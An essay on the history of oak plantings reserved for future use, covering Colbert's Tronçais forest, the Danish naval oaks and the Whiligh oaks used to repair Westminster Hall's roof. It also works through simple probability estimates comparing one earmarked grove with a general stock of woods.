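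The details of the Swedish anecdote have started to change too. Johansson (1994) writes in *Ekskog och skeppsbygge av ek*, a student paper on forest history, that the oaks were planted in about 1690 and reported ready 300 years later. The Danes tell of a forestry commissioner who telephoned Queen Margrethe early this century to say that her navy's oaks were ripe. The International Oak Society thinks the call is an urban myth.

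### Oaks for warships

The best-known planting of this kind is at Tronçais in central France. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, issued a forest ordinance in 1669, partly so that the navy would no longer depend on imported timber. The Laboratorium's *Centuries of Foresight* quotes the historian Fernand Braudel, who wrote that oaks planted in 1670 for the navy of the 19th century were still standing, and that Colbert "had thought of everything except the steamship."

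The plan at Tronçais, though, seems to have failed long before steamships. According to *Zoom on Tronçais forest, an exceptional heritage* (2018), by the timber company Charlois, woodmen cleared the forest parcel by parcel for about 50 years after Colbert's reforms, leaving some twenty seed trees per hectare. By 1735 there was nothing left worth cutting, and felling didn't resume until 1779. Today's tall forest owes more to Buffévent, a forester who arrived in 1832, set up nurseries and grew the oaks in stands of even age. Charlois sells Tronçais oak and has no obvious reason to play down the Colbert connection. The Ministère de la Culture's *Fiche d'inventaire du patrimoine culturel immatériel*, a French government heritage record, also credits Buffévent with introducing this method, in 1835.

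Some very old oaks survived, but not all of them were Colbert's. INA's *A la découverte de la futaie Colbert* (2022) reproduces a 1991 television report in which the presenter describes a tree felled in 1970 at the age of 330. It must have started growing in about 1640, almost thirty years before the ordinance. The tourist office Auvergne Destination says some oaks lived past 350 because their shape made them useless as timber.

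The oaks that foresters did raise at Tronçais grew close together and came up too straight for shipbuilders, who needed curved pieces for hulls. But coopers prize the wood's fine, even grain for wine barrels.

Danish foresters took more trouble over shape. They wanted crooked oaks for ships' frames, and in the 1830s one of them, C. V. Oppermann, experimented with cutting into young trunks and bending them. Shaping a tree for one job makes it less useful for most others. When Nielsen and a colleague tried Oppermann's method again in 1958, foresters generally wanted straight trunks for planks and veneer.

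The Danish planting is the fairest test of an earmark, because so much of it went well. In 1804 the government approved a plan to grow oak on a third of the royal forests in North Zealand, and the work became urgent when Britain seized the Danish-Norwegian navy in 1807. Iron ships began to replace large wooden ones after 1860, when the trees planted in response were about 50 years old. A century later, Nielsen calculated that the old oaks in the state forests of North Zealand could supply 19 ships of the line and 17 frigates, exactly the number that Denmark had lost in 1807 and 1808. The planters had left enough oak to meet the need they foresaw, but by then nobody wanted wooden warships.

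The timber still sold. Danish yards in about 1960 were using some 12,000 cubic metres of hardwood a year, almost as much as Nielsen's estimate for the late 18th century, mostly in fishing cutters and small freighters. Craftsmen have since used the navy's oaks for footbridges in Copenhagen and for 150 Hans Wegner chairs. An earmark can therefore fail without wasting the trees, provided that someone is free to treat them as a general stock and use them for something else.

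### One grove against many woods

A 2009 Quiet Babylon post argued that the plan in the story is "incredibly fragile". The hall might burn down before the oaks were big enough, or the one grove might burn. The foresters might all die before telling anyone, or the college might never think to ask them. In practice, the college avoided these problems because it had oaks in many places and an officer who regularly inspected them. The post applied Brand's closing line about how to run a culture to this practice instead.

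Danish officials had much the same disagreement in the 1780s. A royal order of 1782 called for 50 new oak enclosures near the coast, under naval control. The head of the forest service objected. His successor, Linstow, proposed in 1784 that the state instead protect every healthy oak stand it already had and sow acorns in suitable clearings.

macforester's *Building clocks and growing oaks* (2014), a blog post by a forester who had heard Hillis tell the oak story on the radio, makes a stronger claim for the general stock. Good management can meet a need that nobody "could have accurately forecast", because it keeps trees of many sizes and grades available. The oaks of Whiligh, an estate in Sussex, are a good example. According to Country Life's *From woodland to Westminster*, a shipwright chose three of them, between 180 and 200 years old, for a replica of the Anglo-Saxon ship buried at Sutton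 Hoo. Those trees started growing a century before archaeologists dug up the burial in 1939.

The forester also praises the planters' sense of duty to later generations. This may give the planters too much credit, since many oaks in a managed wood seed themselves, although people still have to let them grow.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that twenty foresters serve for 25 years each, which covers 500 years and requires 19 handovers. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time, the instruction's chance of surviving is 0.95^19, or about 38%. At 99%, it is about 83%. These figures cover only the third condition on the list, and including the other four would lower them.

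Now suppose that the college has five ordinary woods, each with a 40% chance of containing suitable oak when the roof fails. The college needs only one of them to have it. The chance that none does is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the college finds its beams about 92% of the time. To do as well, the foresters would have to get 99.6% of their handovers right, because they need every handover to work.

The general stock doesn't do better with every set of numbers. If each wood has only a 20% chance, five together have about a 67% chance, which is lower than that of the more reliable foresters. The real college may have been unable to find or afford large oak in 1786, as Goddard presumed. If so, Quiet Babylon was too confident in joking that the college could have burned down its hall three years in a row and still had enough oak.

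The sums also depend on each handover and each wood being independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. A written order makes the foresters' chances better than the sums suggest, because a forester who was never told about it can look it up. The woods aren't independent if the college sells all its big oaks at once.

### Westminster Hall and Whiligh

The closest real parallel to the Oxford story is the repair of Westminster Hall. Beetles had infested its medieval roof, the repair committee included entomologists, and the new oak came from a country estate that had supposedly supplied the original timber. Newspapers and magazines told this story decades before Bateson told his. Somebody may have confused the two halls, though no known document connects them.

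The repair began without a reserve of oak. Hansard (1914) records that in June 1914 Benn acknowledged that the government was having difficulty getting a proper supply. One possible source was Whiligh, an estate near Wadhurst in Sussex. Its owner, George Courthope, was a member of parliament and might lose his seat if he signed a contract with the government. Another member suggested that he could solve the problem by giving the trees away.

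Whiligh did supply the oak, but the engineers replaced less than 10% of the hall's roof timber, according to UK Parliament. Replacing every decayed beam would have meant rebuilding almost the whole roof, so they hid a steel frame among the old timbers to carry the load. Most of the oak in a grove big enough for a new roof would have been surplus.

*Country Life* (1947), a column in The Spectator, reports Courthope's calculation that the repair oaks "must have been youngsters" when their neighbours were felled for the original roof. The ages are plausible. *Vic Keegan's Lost London 19 the oak roof of Westminster Hall* quotes Courthope telling the Commons in 1938 that a number of the trees had more than 600 annual rings. An oak of that age felled between 1914 and 1923 would have been at least 70 in 1393, but too small for the largest timbers. *The Development Of The English Timber Roof Part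 11*, part of an old architectural history copied online by Chest of Books, estimates that one of the hall's posts needed a trunk nearly four feet thick.

It is more doubtful that the repair oaks grew beside the trees felled for the original roof. Ring counts show that the repair oaks were alive in 1393, but not where Richard II's carpenters got their timber. Earl Beauchamp, the minister responsible for the building, told the Lords in 1914 that the original accounts traced a large part of it to the king's park at Odiham, a wood belonging to the Abbot of St Albans, and another at Kingston. The old architectural history says that the oak came chiefly from a royal wood in Sussex called Pettelwode. An Irish member claimed that some of it came from Cratloe in County Clare. None of these sources mentions Whiligh.

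In 1952 the works minister, David Eccles, said that about 96% of the oak came from Wadhurst (Hansard, 1952), which seems to support the tradition. If he meant the whole roof, this contradicts the medieval accounts, so he may have meant only the repairs. One detail of the tradition, that the same family supplied the wood both times (The Spectator, 1929), is certainly wrong, because the Courthopes acquired Whiligh by marriage in 1515, more than a century after the first roof was built.

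The owners of Whiligh left some large trees standing for six centuries, but there is no sign that anyone reserved them for Westminster Hall. Almost all the oaks on the estate are self-sown, and it has sent timber to Hampton Court, the Royal Hospital in Chelsea and a cathedral in New Zealand. The government would hardly have needed to ask in 1914 whether it could get any oaks if the owners had been saving them for the Hall.

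### The temptation to sell

Leaving large trees standing takes restraint, because every generation can sell them. New College lost thousands under one careless warden in the 17th century. In late 18th-century Denmark, when oak was expensive, many estate buyers raised most of the purchase price by felling the woods. An earmark might prevent this by giving the owner a reason not to sell.

The invented numbers can show how much that would help. If there is a 30% chance that the college has sold all its big oaks shortly before the roof fails, its five woods have only a 65% chance of providing the beams, and even a hundred woods could not raise that above 70%. Adding a separate grove that has a 38% chance of working, and that the college would spare in a sale, raises the chance of getting beams to about 78%. With no risk of a sale, the same grove would raise it only from 92% to 95%. An earmark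 is therefore most useful to an owner who is likely to sell everything else.

That assumes people respect the earmark. Danish forest laws from 1670 on required people to spare oaks fit for ships, but Nielsen says they had almost no effect. In Sweden, the Crown's claim to oaks on farmland made matters worse. Farmers couldn't touch a grown oak even in the middle of a field, so they destroyed the seedlings. According to Johansson, when a reform of 1830 let farmers buy the rights to their oaks, they looked after the trees and replanted what they cut.

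Earmarking seems to work better for trees that are already large. After the loss of the fleet in 1807, the Danish navy inspected standing oaks and marked the ones it wanted. Because these trees were already large, nobody had to remember the order for centuries, although a few were still standing in about 1960, when they were no longer needed.

Whiligh nearly became an earmarked wood in the same way. After Courthope died, his woodlands came up for sale, and in February 1956, according to Hansard (1956), Captain Duncan asked the government to buy them so that oak for Westminster Hall could always come from the same estate. Henry Brooke, answering for the Chancellor, promised only to consider the idea if the heirs offered the woods in payment of death duties. When Duncan pointed out that the woods were already on the market, Brooke replied that he had read so in *The Times*, but that this was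 "rather different".
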